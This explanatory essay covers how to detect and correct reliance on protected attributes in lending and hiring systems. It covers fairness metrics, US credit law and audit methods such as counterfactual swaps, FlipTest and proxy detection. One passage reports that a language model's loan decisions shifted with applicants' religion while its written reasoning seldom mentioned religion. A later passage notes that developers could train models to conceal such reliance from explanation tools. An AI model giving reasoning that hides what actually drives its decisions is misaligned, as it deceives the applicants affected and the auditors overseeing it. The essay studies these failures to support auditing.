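# Can a deployed decision system detect and correct its own use of prohibited factors?

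## What does it mean for a system to rely on a prohibited factor?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or sort people. Banks use them to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and hospitals to rank patients by need. Some are conventional classifiers, statistical models that turn figures about a person into a score. Others are large language models, which take an application as text and write a decision, usually with reasons.

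Many countries forbid certain decisions from depending on protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as race, sex, religion and age. A prohibited factor is a protected attribute, or a stand-in for one, that the decision maker may not use in a given decision. A system relies on a factor if the factor has a causal effect on the decision, meaning that changing the factor, or the information that stands for it, would change the output. By this definition, a system can rely on race even if it holds no record of anyone's race. Even a large difference in rejection rates between groups doesn't prove reliance.

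### A loan scorer with no race column

An invented lender uses a scorer that gives each applicant up to 100 points for income, debts and payment history, subtracts 10 points if the applicant has a South postcode, and approves anyone left with 60 or more. The data has no field for race. The penalty arose when the developers fitted the scorer to the lender's past decisions, not because anyone chose it. Loan officers used to turn South applicants away more often.

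Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. In group A, 800 live in North and 200 in South; in group B, 200 live in North and 800 in South. The groups' finances are alike. In each group, and in each postcode, 50% of applicants earn 70 points or more (strong), 30% earn 60 to 69 (middling) and 20% earn less than 60 (weak). The penalty doesn't change the outcome for strong or weak applicants, but middling applicants get the loan only if they live in North. The lender therefore approves 740 people from group A (500 strong, 240 middling) and 560 from group B (500 strong, 60 middling).

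This scorer relies on postcode, which is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The scorer would be using a protected attribute directly if it had a race column and penalized one of the values in it.

A gap in approvals can also arise without either. Suppose the lender drops the penalty, and group B's applicants have weaker finances: 300 strong, 200 middling and 500 weak. The scorer now approves 800 people from group A and 500 from group B. The gap has grown from 18 percentage points to 30, but moving an applicant from South to North doesn't change the decision. This gap is an outcome disparity, meaning a difference between groups in decisions or error rates, whatever its cause.

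Group B may have weaker finances because of past discrimination, in which case income also carries information about race and is as much a proxy as postcode. Objecting to the use of postcode but not income therefore requires a justification. In the invented data, the justification is that finances predict repayment, while postcode adds nothing for a lender who already knows the finances. Real data are rarely this clear. A postcode may carry real information about local layoffs or house prices, and a lender may give income more weight than its link to repayment warrants. Someone has to decide which inputs may legitimately affect the decision, because the data alone cannot determine that.

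### Why deleting the column does not settle the matter

Deleting the race column from a model's data prevents the model from using race directly, but it can still use proxies for race. Developers sometimes answer a charge of bias by pointing out that the model has no access to race, as the invented lender could, but this answer doesn't address proxies.

Guessing an applicant's group from the postcode alone will be right 80% of the time. Suppose the applicant's college is just as informative, and that college and postcode are unrelated within each group. When both point to group A, the odds are 16 to 1 that the applicant belongs to it, or about 94%. A model with several dozen columns can in effect reconstruct the missing group column, and training will push it to do so whenever that helps it match past decisions. The lender could delete postcode and college as well, but other columns may then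 act as proxies, and each deletion can also remove information about repayment.

Deleting the group labels also prevents the lender from computing the 74% and 56% figures, which are the simplest evidence that anything is wrong. Laws that restrict the collection of group data can have the same effect.

A language model's input may have no column for a protected attribute that could be deleted, since the signal sits in names, hobbies and stray sentences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for reliance on such signals in synthetic loan applications using a counterfactual swap, which changes only the signal of a protected attribute in an input and compares the two decisions. On 2,500 applications, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair that differed by a single sentence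 about religious affiliation, the model's written reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across all the pairs in which the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses did.

The shift favoured the minority applicants, which some readers will find less troubling, but it is still reliance. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and they leave open whether a given shift is unfair. This distinction is sensible because an experiment can establish that a sentence about religion changes loan decisions, but whether it may do so is a matter for law or policy.

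### Three formulas that can disagree

Researchers have turned the idea of equal treatment into several formulas, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. Write $A$ for the applicant's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

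For the postcode scorer it is 0.74 − 0.56 = 0.18.

Equalised odds is a condition on errors. It holds if

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

This means the lender approves the same share of people who would repay in both groups, and the same share of people who would default. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot check this from its own records without further assumptions. In the invented case, we can assume that 96% of strong applicants, 80% of middling ones and 40% of weak ones would repay, whatever their group.

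Counterfactual invariance concerns single applications instead of rates. If $f$ is the scorer and $x_{A \leftarrow a}$ is application $x$ as it would read if the applicant belonged to group $a$, the condition is

$$f(x_{A \leftarrow a}) = f(x_{A \leftarrow b}) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The result of a swap test depends on how much of the application changes along with the group. If only a race field changes, the postcode scorer passes because it has no race field. If the postcode changes too, the scorer fails for every middling applicant. A system that relies on a proxy can therefore pass a swap test that changes too little.

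The table applies the formulas to the two scorers above and adds a case in which the lender keeps the postcode penalty but group B's applicants have stronger finances (700 strong, 200 middling, 100 weak).

| Scorer and applicants | Approved, A / B | Good payers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B | Same decision if postcode changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode penalty, equal finances | 74% / 56% | 84% / 66% | 34% / 16% | No |
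| Postcode penalty, B stronger | 74% / 74% | 84% / 81% | 34% / 28% | No |
| No penalty, B weaker | 80% / 50% | 90% / 69% | 40% / 15% | Yes |

In the middle row, the demographic parity gap is zero, so anyone who compares approval rates will find no problem. Yet the penalty denies loans to 160 middling applicants in group B, against 60 in group A. The gap is zero because group B's better finances happen to offset this difference. In the bottom row, the scorer ignores postcode entirely but has the widest gap in the table.

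Equalised odds and demographic parity also pull apart from each other. Suppose a scorer approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so that equalised odds holds exactly. If 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay and 500 of 1,000 in group B, the lender approves 760 and 550, a gap of 21 points. This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let $t$ be the approval rate for good payers, $u$ the approval rate for defaulters, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the shares of each group that would repay. Each group's approval rate is $t r + u(1-r)$, so the gap between them is

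$$(t-u)(r_A-r_B)$$

This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the scorer approves defaulters at the same rate as good payers, which would make it useless. So where repayment rates differ, a lender with a useful scorer cannot meet both conditions.

None of the three formulas separates the routes by which a person's group can affect the decision. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) proposes a way to measure these routes separately in résumé screening. It takes the total effect of changing a person's group and subtracts the direct effect, which does not pass through any other feature of the person. It then splits the rest between job-relevant qualifications (education and work experience) and demographic proxies (name and address). The paper calls the proxy route "redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

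The method carries over to the middle row of the table. Let $m(i,j)$ be the approval rate for people with the finances of group $i$ and the postcodes of group $j$. Then $m(A,A)=0.74$, $m(A,B)=0.56$, $m(B,A)=0.86$ and $m(B,B)=0.74$. The effect of postcode depends on whose finances one holds fixed, so Yu and colleagues average over the two possible orders:

$$\text{postcode effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.74-0.56)+(0.86-0.74)\big] = +0.15$$

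$$\text{finance effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.74-0.86)+(0.56-0.74)\big] = -0.15$$

The total effect is zero because group A has a 15-point advantage through postcode and a 15-point disadvantage through finances. One reason to split the total effect by pathway is to reveal effects that cancel out. Yu and colleagues applied this split to four language models and four models that also process images, using 60,800 résumés modelled on US population statistics. They identified five patterns of discrimination that did not show up in aggregate figures.

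The weak point is how features are sorted into legitimate and illegitimate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is one plausible choice among several. If the invented lender persuaded a court that postcode is a fair measure of risk, the same 15 points would count as permitted, with no change in the arithmetic.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, whether openly or behind a pretext. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

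In an employment case of that kind, the plaintiff first shows a disparity, often with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the rule were applied to loans, the postcode scorer with equal finances would fail, at 56/74 or 76%. The scorer with no penalty would also fail, at 50/80 or 63%, but the lender would have a much better defence. The case where the penalty and the finances cancel out would pass, at 100%.

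The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on a "prohibited basis". The term covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age (provided the applicant is able to enter a contract), income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the act, endorsed an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Under its official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well.

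The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, no longer applies the effects test. It proposed dropping the test in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Under the new commentary, neutral criteria break the law only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

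The dispute is mainly about the wording of the act. The CFPB argued that the statute has no language about effects, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. Opponents pointed to congressional reports from the 1970s that cite *Griggs*, and to decades of agencies and courts reading the act as covering effects. The CFPB also worried that lenders who fear impact claims will start to balance outcomes by race, which is itself disparate treatment. The same concern applies to any technical correction that treats groups differently. Critics replied that intent is hard to prove, especially with AI-driven credit models. The CFPB answered that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, and that impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might widen access to credit.

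The critics seem to me to be right on this point, at least for systems that learn. The invented penalty is a clear case of reliance on a proxy, and nobody designed it. It could have been challenged under the effects test, but it fits the new text badly. A lender that discovers the penalty and keeps it faces more legal risk, since one could argue that it now applies the proxy knowingly. But knowledge is not the same as intention, and the CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence of discrimination is enough.

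The change does not affect state laws or disparate-impact claims for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the main effects in credit cards, personal loans, some car finance and some small-business credit. The states and the federal government are moving in opposite directions. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had broad disparate-impact rules since late 2025, and mortgage lenders have sued to stop them (Lee,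 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

The federal rule is being challenged in court. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over it, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second suit against the rule. A lender in late 2026 thus faces different tests for the same scorer, depending on the kind of loan and the state.

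### What "self-monitoring" can mean

Suppose the lender wants its system to detect the postcode penalty by itself. People use "self-monitoring" for at least three arrangements. One is a runtime monitor, separate software that observes the system's decisions as it runs and estimates its bias or raises an alarm. The monitor could compute the 18-point gap from a log of decisions and group labels, without access to the model's internals. If it tracked only approval rates, it would not detect the penalty in the case where the penalty and the finances cancel out.

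A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. Engineers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read an attribute from these activations. If a probe recovers an applicant's group, the model holds that information in some form but may not use it in the decision.

The remaining option is to ask the model for a self-report, its own account of which factors drive its decisions and how strongly. A points-based scorer cannot give one, but a language model nearly always will. This makes the method easy to use, though its accuracy is an open question. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, is a related kind of evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as one more output to check against behaviour, since in their loan results the model's reasoning mostly left out a factor that was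 changing its decisions. They call this an unverbalized bias.

These methods can give conflicting results on the same model. A monitor may show no gap between racial groups while a probe easily recovers race, and the model may generate a denial that race affects its decisions whether or not it does.

Whichever of them the lender uses, it has three tasks: detection, correction and verification. Detection means establishing that a prohibited factor affects decisions, and by how much. Correction means changing the inputs, the model or its outputs so that the factor no longer affects decisions, either directly or through other columns that reveal it. Verification means giving an outsider good grounds to believe that the reliance has gone. This is harder than it looks, because the lender could keep the postcode penalty and lower the cut-off for group B until both groups had the same approval rate.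 Reports of approval rates would then show no gap, but an applicant from group B whose finances cleared the new cut-off by less than 10 points would still get the loan in North and not in South.

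## How can an auditor test whether a classifier uses a protected attribute?

To find a penalty that approval rates don't show, an auditor has to change something about the applicants and see which decisions change. Several methods do this on a fixed model, one that stays the same during the audit. They differ in what the auditor changes and in whether the auditor has to read the model's code or only submit applications.

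### Swapping the attribute and counting the flips

To run a counterfactual swap, an auditor needs a set of applications, the ability to submit them, and a way to change what signals the protected attribute. The auditor submits each application with and without the change and records the pairs in which the decisions differ.

Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, tested neural networks by changing each person's recorded sex and counting how many predictions flipped. One network predicted whether a person in US census data earned over $50,000. Changing the sex column and swapping "husband" and "wife" wherever either appeared flipped 386 of 8,257 test predictions. Another network predicted whether a German borrower was a good credit risk, and changing sex flipped 28 of 200 predictions. When they retrained the census network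 without the sex column, swapping "husband" and "wife" still flipped predictions. A network trained on census records balanced so that men and women had high incomes at the same rate also relied on sex, with 1,486 predictions flipping.

If a classifier always returns the same decision for the same input, a single change in its decision after an edit proves that it uses whatever the auditor edited. A language model may return different decisions for the same application, so the auditor also has to resubmit unchanged applications to measure how often decisions change by chance.

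Whether the flips favour one group is a separate, statistical question. McNemar's test answers it using only the discordant pairs, those in which the two versions received different decisions. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 60 get the loan only in the group A version and 40 only in the group B version, a gap of 2 percentage points. If the attribute had no net effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ and $c$ as the two counts, the statistic is

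$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|60-40|-1)^2}{60+40}=3.61$$

This falls just short of 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 1 in the numerator is a continuity correction, which adjusts for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Without it the statistic would be 4.00 and the result would count as significant, so the auditor should choose the version before seeing the data. (An exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.057, which agrees with the corrected version.)

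With four times the data in the same proportions, the counts are 240 and 160 and the statistic is about 15.6. The gap is still 2 points, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, at this rate of flips, needs roughly 2,000 pairs. Comparing unrelated applicants would require a much larger sample. With 1,000 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, compared with 1 point for the same number of matched pairs.

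A model can use the attribute and still produce a low McNemar statistic. If changing the attribute flipped 50 decisions in each direction, the test result would not be significant, even though 100 decisions had changed. The auditor should therefore report the number of discordant pairs along with the test result.

The main failure of the swap, as the postcode scorer showed, is that it can change too little and leave a proxy in place.

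### Randomising one input at a time

Instead of exchanging two values, an auditor can replace a column with random draws. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built a family of measures on this idea. The auditor needs a dataset of applicants and the ability to query the model, and begins by choosing a quantity of interest $Q$, such as the approval rate for women. The auditor then replaces input $i$ for each person with a value drawn at random from the whole population, leaves the other inputs alone, and computes

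$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Here $X$ stands for the original applicants and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same applicants with input $i$ redrawn.

In one example, a moving company's hiring system receives both gender and weight-lifting ability, which are strongly correlated. The system approves 20% of women. Randomising gender changes nothing, while randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. An analyst concludes that the system uses lifting ability, for which the company may have a business-necessity defence.

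Half of the invented lender's applicants live in each postcode area. If the auditor redraws postcodes at random, group B's approval rate rises from 56% to 65%, so postcode has an influence of −9 points on it. Group A's rate falls from 74% to 65%, so the 18-point gap disappears. The choice of $Q$ matters more when group B's stronger finances offset the penalty. Redrawing postcodes then raises group B's rate from 74% to 80% and lowers group A's to 65%, which opens a gap of 15 points. An auditor who measures influence on the gap would find that postcode reduces disparity, while one who measures influence on group B's approval rate would find that postcode lowers that rate by 6 points.

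Some inputs may matter only in combination. Suppose a model approves only people who are old and have a high income. For someone who is young and poor, changing either input alone has no effect, but changing both does. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no input had any influence on its own. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomise sets of inputs and average each input's added effect over all the orders in which inputs could join the set. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players.

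One of their reports concerns a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom an income classifier placed in the low bracket despite capital gains of over $14,000. Marital status, relationship and education influenced the result most, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected. A different classifier marked another person as likely to have been arrested although he had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, age and gender influenced that result most.

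This measure is weak when the protected column is missing from the model's inputs. In the census data, removing gender from a logistic regression necessarily reduced its influence from 0.036 to 0, but the correlation between gender and the model's decisions only fell from 0.218 to 0.215. The measure can still expose a proxy if the auditor suspects the right column and randomises it.

### Obscuring the attribute in every other column

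*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that requires query access to the model and applicant data with the protected attribute recorded. The auditor alters the other columns just enough that nobody could predict the attribute from them, then runs the unchanged model on the altered data. If accuracy drops, the model had been using information about the attribute, directly or through proxies.

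For a numerical column such as income, the procedure replaces the value at each rank within a group with the median of the values at that rank across groups. With two groups, for example, the tenth percentile of income in each becomes the midpoint of the two tenth percentiles. People keep their rank within their own group, which preserves much of the useful information. For a categorical column, the procedure changes entries so that each category makes up the same share of every group.

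In the lender's data, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in North. The procedure relabels 300 people in each group to bring both shares to 50%. If it chooses them at random, 90 of the 300 in each group are middling applicants, whose decisions flip. In total, 180 people get a different decision, or 9% of all applicants. Adler and colleagues call this variant consistency, because it compares the new decisions with the old ones instead of with the true outcomes. They introduced it because accuracy gave erratic rankings for poor models, and in one case rose as they obscured a column.

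A test of the method used 6,000 artificial items in which column A held the row number $i$, B held $2i$ and C held $-i$. A decision tree trained on them used only A. An earlier audit that randomised columns assigned no influence to B or C. Obscuring either one, however, reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%, close to the 50% from obscuring A, because hiding either column also hides the same information in A.

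This test can miss reliance on a protected attribute because it treats columns one at a time. Suppose applicants in group A either live in North and attended college X or live in South and attended college Y, while those in group B either live in North and attended Y or live in South and attended X. If each group is split evenly between its two combinations, neither column alone reveals the group, so the test leaves both unchanged. A model that uses both columns can still identify the group perfectly.

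The test can also flag too much. If income differs by race, obscuring race also changes the income values in the data, and any resulting change in decisions counts as indirect influence. The score does not distinguish this influence from redlining.

### The objection that swapped applicants are unrealistic

In the census data, every "wife" is female and every "husband" male. If an auditor changes only the sex column, the model receives records of female husbands, a combination absent from its training data, and its output may reveal little about how it treats real people. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) make this objection to tests that change inputs artificially in *FlipTest*. Yu and colleagues also object that writing a demographic signal into an existing résumé breaks the realistic links between that signal and education, experience and address.

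One reply is that the test is meant to break these links. A woman with an unusually strong lifting record may be rare among the moving company's applicants, but the law protects her as much as anyone else, and her unusual combination of traits lets the auditor separate the effect of gender from that of strength. The objection is also weaker for some swaps, such as changing a sentence about religion in a loan application, which leaves the application ordinary. The problem is most serious for flexible models and for attributes closely tied to other columns. The auditor can at least change tied columns together, as Ruggeri and colleagues did with "husband" and "wife".

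FlipTest avoids artificial people by matching members of the two groups. The auditor supplies applicants from both groups, query access to the model and a measure of distance between people. FlipTest then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method that minimizes the total distance between matched people, to give each woman, for example, a similar male counterpart. It outputs two "flipsets", one of women the model rejects while accepting their counterparts and one of the reverse. It also ranks the features that differ most between the women in each set and their counterparts. Exact matching is slow and unstable on large datasets, so Black and colleagues train a neural network to generate approximate counterparts.

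Researchers tried the test on Chicago police data, using a classifier they had deliberately biased by giving extra weight to narcotics arrests. Of the 3,683 black subjects whom the classifier marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black subjects marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. The feature report correctly ranked narcotics arrests first.

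A model trained to equalise hiring rates hired 27% of men and 30% of women, which looks fair, but out of 10,000 women it disadvantaged 715 relative to their counterparts and favoured 1,215. The favoured women tended to have much longer hair, which the model was using as a stand-in for gender. These counts are inexact because the matching was approximate. With exact matching, the two flipsets would differ in size by the difference in hires, about 300 here, but they differed by 500. When Black and colleagues matched two samples of 10,000 from identical distributions, the approximation still produced 167 flips one way and 148 the other.

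Using realistic counterparts weakens the conclusion an auditor can draw from a flip. A woman and her counterpart may differ in work experience as well as gender, so gender may not have caused the different decision. In one artificial example, a model judged people only by their number of prior arrests, and one group had more arrests than the other. FlipTest put 2,572 of 10,000 people in one flipset and none in the other, although the model applied the same rule to everyone. This result is a false alarm only if arrests are a legitimate factor.

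An auditor can also answer the objection by modeling how the attribute shapes the other features, then regenerating those features after the swap. Earlier researchers had built such a model for law school applicants, assuming that race affects test scores and grades while an underlying level of knowledge stays fixed. Black and colleagues compared counterfactuals from that model with their own matches. The model found 811 disadvantaged black applicants, and the matches found 835. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one dataset, and there is no known correct answer to check either method against.

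The tests give different figures even for the simple postcode scorer when the groups have equal finances. The penalty changes decisions only for middling applicants, who make up 30% of each group, so each test's result depends on how many postcodes it changes.

| Test | People whose postcode changes | People whose decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap every postcode | 100% | 30% |
| FlipTest, matching B to A | 60% of group B | 18% of group B |
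| Redraw postcodes at random | 50% | 15% |
| Obscure group membership | 30% | 9% |

All four figures are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a numerical attribution is meaningful only once the analyst has specified the intervention. Nobody can interpret a report of "15% influence" unless the auditor also names the intervention.

### Looking inside the model for a proxy

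An auditor with access to the code can search it directly for a proxy for the protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a program as using a proxy when the result of an intermediate step is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result changes the final decision.

The paper's examples show why both are necessary. Suppose a bank lends only in two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly black. Postcode predicts race and affects the decision, but the answer to "is the applicant in one of these two postcodes?" is not associated with race, so there is no proxy use. A second bank singles out the white postcodes but disguises this by also offering loans to people who will probably decline them because they have little interest in borrowing. In the paper's version, race and loan offers are then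 uncorrelated, so a check of outcomes finds no association, but the program still contains a step that sorts applicants by race and affects what they are offered.

The measure of association between an intermediate result $X$ and the attribute $Z$ is

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 when each determines the other. It works in both directions because, with enough columns, the inputs as a whole will predict almost any attribute, and a one-way measure would condemn nearly every model. The measure of influence is the probability that the decision changes when the intermediate result comes from another random applicant.

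The detection algorithm goes through every subexpression in the program and lists those that exceed a threshold on both measures. A person then judges whether each use is acceptable. In the lender's scorer, it would reach the term "South postcode, subtract 10". The influence of this term is 0.15 and its association with group is

$$d=1-\frac{0.72+0.72}{1.72}\approx 0.16$$

A postcode that identifies the group correctly 80% of the time scores only 0.16 out of 1. An auditor using a threshold of 0.2, which sounds strict, would miss the penalty.

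The algorithm provably finds every case that fits the definition, but the definition leaves out cases where many weak proxies can have a large combined effect while each stays below the threshold. The method also needs a sample of people whose protected attribute is known, and a program made of readable parts, such as a decision tree or a linear model. It assumes that the company supplies the real code.

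An auditor needs access to the code because, as Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues prove, no definition of use can meet four natural requirements if it considers only what functions compute and ignores how the program is written. Two of these requirements are that replacing race with a perfect predictor of race must still count as use, and that a model whose inputs are independent of race cannot be using it. Such a definition fails because a proxy can cancel out in the computation as a whole. In a large neural network, individual arithmetic steps rarely correspond to anything like "South postcode", so engineers would need some other way to divide the network into meaningful parts.

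### Separating direct, job-relevant and proxy effects

An auditor who finds that an attribute affects a classifier's output still needs to know whether the effect runs through a permitted route. In *PopResume*, Yu and colleagues estimate the effect through each route by supposing that the attribute changes while some of its consequences stay the same. To measure the direct effect of sex, for example, they estimate how a résumé's score would change if sex changed from female to male but qualifications, name and address remained what they would have been for a woman.

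These estimates depend on realistic links between features, so the researchers built their own dataset. They took sex, race, age, state and education from the records of people aged 18 to 44 in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large US government survey. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names from Social Security records, matched to sex and age, and surnames from census figures by race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé for one of five occupations.

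Language models and image-reading models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a given job. The models dated from 2023 to 2025 and included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Four models scored résumés for each combination of five occupations, three résumé formats and two attributes, for a total of 120 evaluations.

In 53 of these, there were significant effects through both qualifications and proxies. In 6, the effect ran only through qualifications, which an employer could perhaps defend, and in another 6 it ran only through names and addresses. In 6 more, the direct effect and the effect through other features had opposite signs and roughly cancelled. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

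In 49 of the 80 evaluations where the résumé did not state sex or race, the estimated direct effect was significant. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the models inferred the attribute from clues such as names or education and used it directly. But a model that reads only the résumé can respond to sex only through something in the résumé, and the analysis already treats names and addresses as proxies. The estimation also merges variables with many categories into broader groups. If it groups names this way, anything a particular name reveals beyond its group would count as a direct effect. The 49 cases may therefore be proxy effects. That would still matter to an applicant, but it would change what an employer should fix.

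The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true size of each effect in these models. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a known bias to a particular route to see whether their method recovers it. Until someone runs that test, the split is best treated as a guide to where to look.

### What feature attributions can and cannot detect

Many companies already run explanation tools that score each input's contribution to a decision. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs on altered copies of the case. For text, occlusion removes a word and records the change in output, and gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. Prediction sensitivity, a measure for monitoring live systems, also uses gradients. A high score for "Muslim" or "female" seems to be evidence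 that the classifier relies on religion or sex.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested how good this evidence is in hate-speech detection. They used two sets of online comments, four language models and 14 variants of attribution methods. For each comment, they swapped the group it mentioned, such as black for white, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They then compared that change with the attribution score on the identity words.

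The better methods identified the predictions that were most sensitive to the swap. For the model Qwen3-4B and race, the half of predictions with the highest gradient scores shifted by an average of 5.02 percentage points under the swap, against 0.09 for the other half. Even for these scores, though, the correlation between flag and shift within each group and type of answer was a modest 0.19. The model itself flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions as biased, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest. Occlusion and gradient methods that ignored the direction of a word's effect did well, while versions designed to determine the direction did considerably worse.

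Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased versions of each model by their average attribution to identity words. No attribution method consistently matched simply running swaps on a validation set, and attributions did worse than a random ranking at picking the single fairest model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because debiasing changes how a model distributes attributions, so scores from two models are not on the same scale.

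*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) found a similar problem in image classifiers. Tong and Kagal trained networks to tell doctors from nurses, with different mixtures of men and women in each job, and then counted how often a heat map of the important pixels highlighted the face, the hair or another cue to gender. The count was 38 of 200 images for the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, and 32 for the network trained on a balanced mixture, although the accuracy gap between subgroups was 19.4 points for the first network and 2.0 for the second. Without a known unbiased model for comparison, an auditor could not have told from these counts which network was biased.

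The evidence on individual decisions is even weaker. Ruggeri and colleagues checked whether explanations could identify the specific predictions that flipped in their swap. SHAP scores could identify some of them, but LIME and Anchors (a tool that lists the features sufficient to determine a decision) could not. In the census data, the useful SHAP signal was an unusually large score on hours worked per week, so an auditor checking for a large score on sex could have missed it. They also tried defining bias as giving similar people different decisions, and none of the three tools could identify those cases. That result is tentative because some groups contained only one biased prediction, but they caution against relying on explanations to detect bias in individual cases.

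The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible because an attribution method can rank thousands of one model's predictions usefully and still be wrong about many of them. It is therefore little help to a rejected applicant who wants to know why. A developer who wants to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute can also train the model against the explanation tool. Wang and colleagues trained models to reduce attributions to identity words and found that occlusion and most of the better gradient methods still worked, whereas attention-based scores became much less informative. They were training for fairness, though, and a developer intent on concealment might hide the reliance more effectively.

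Both the hate-speech study and the census study judged explanations by comparing them with the results of the swap. An auditor who knows which words or columns to change should therefore run the swap itself, which usually takes less work and tests more directly whether the classifier uses the attribute. Attributions are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to change, because a high score on an unexpected input, such as hours worked, suggests where to look next.

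## What can a monitor detect while the system is running?

A swap test covers one version of a model on one set of applications, and both can change after launch. A runtime monitor can detect problems that arise later. Some monitors check each decision separately, while others track decisions over time and estimate the gap between groups.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

Suppose the invented lender launches its postcode scorer when group B's applicants have stronger finances than group A's. Those finances offset the scorer's penalty on group B's postcodes, so both groups have an approval rate of 74% and a launch test that compares the rates finds no difference. A year later the lender advertises to a wider public, and the new applicants from group B have the same finances as those from group A. Group B's approval rate falls to 56%, although the scorer has not changed. A swap test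 would have exposed the penalty before launch, but only if the auditor had thought to change the postcode.

The model can change too. Developers retrain scoring models on recent decisions, and a lender that rents a language model may receive a new version from the vendor. Even if the model and the applicants stay the same, a fault in the data-preparation software can suddenly put one group at a disadvantage.

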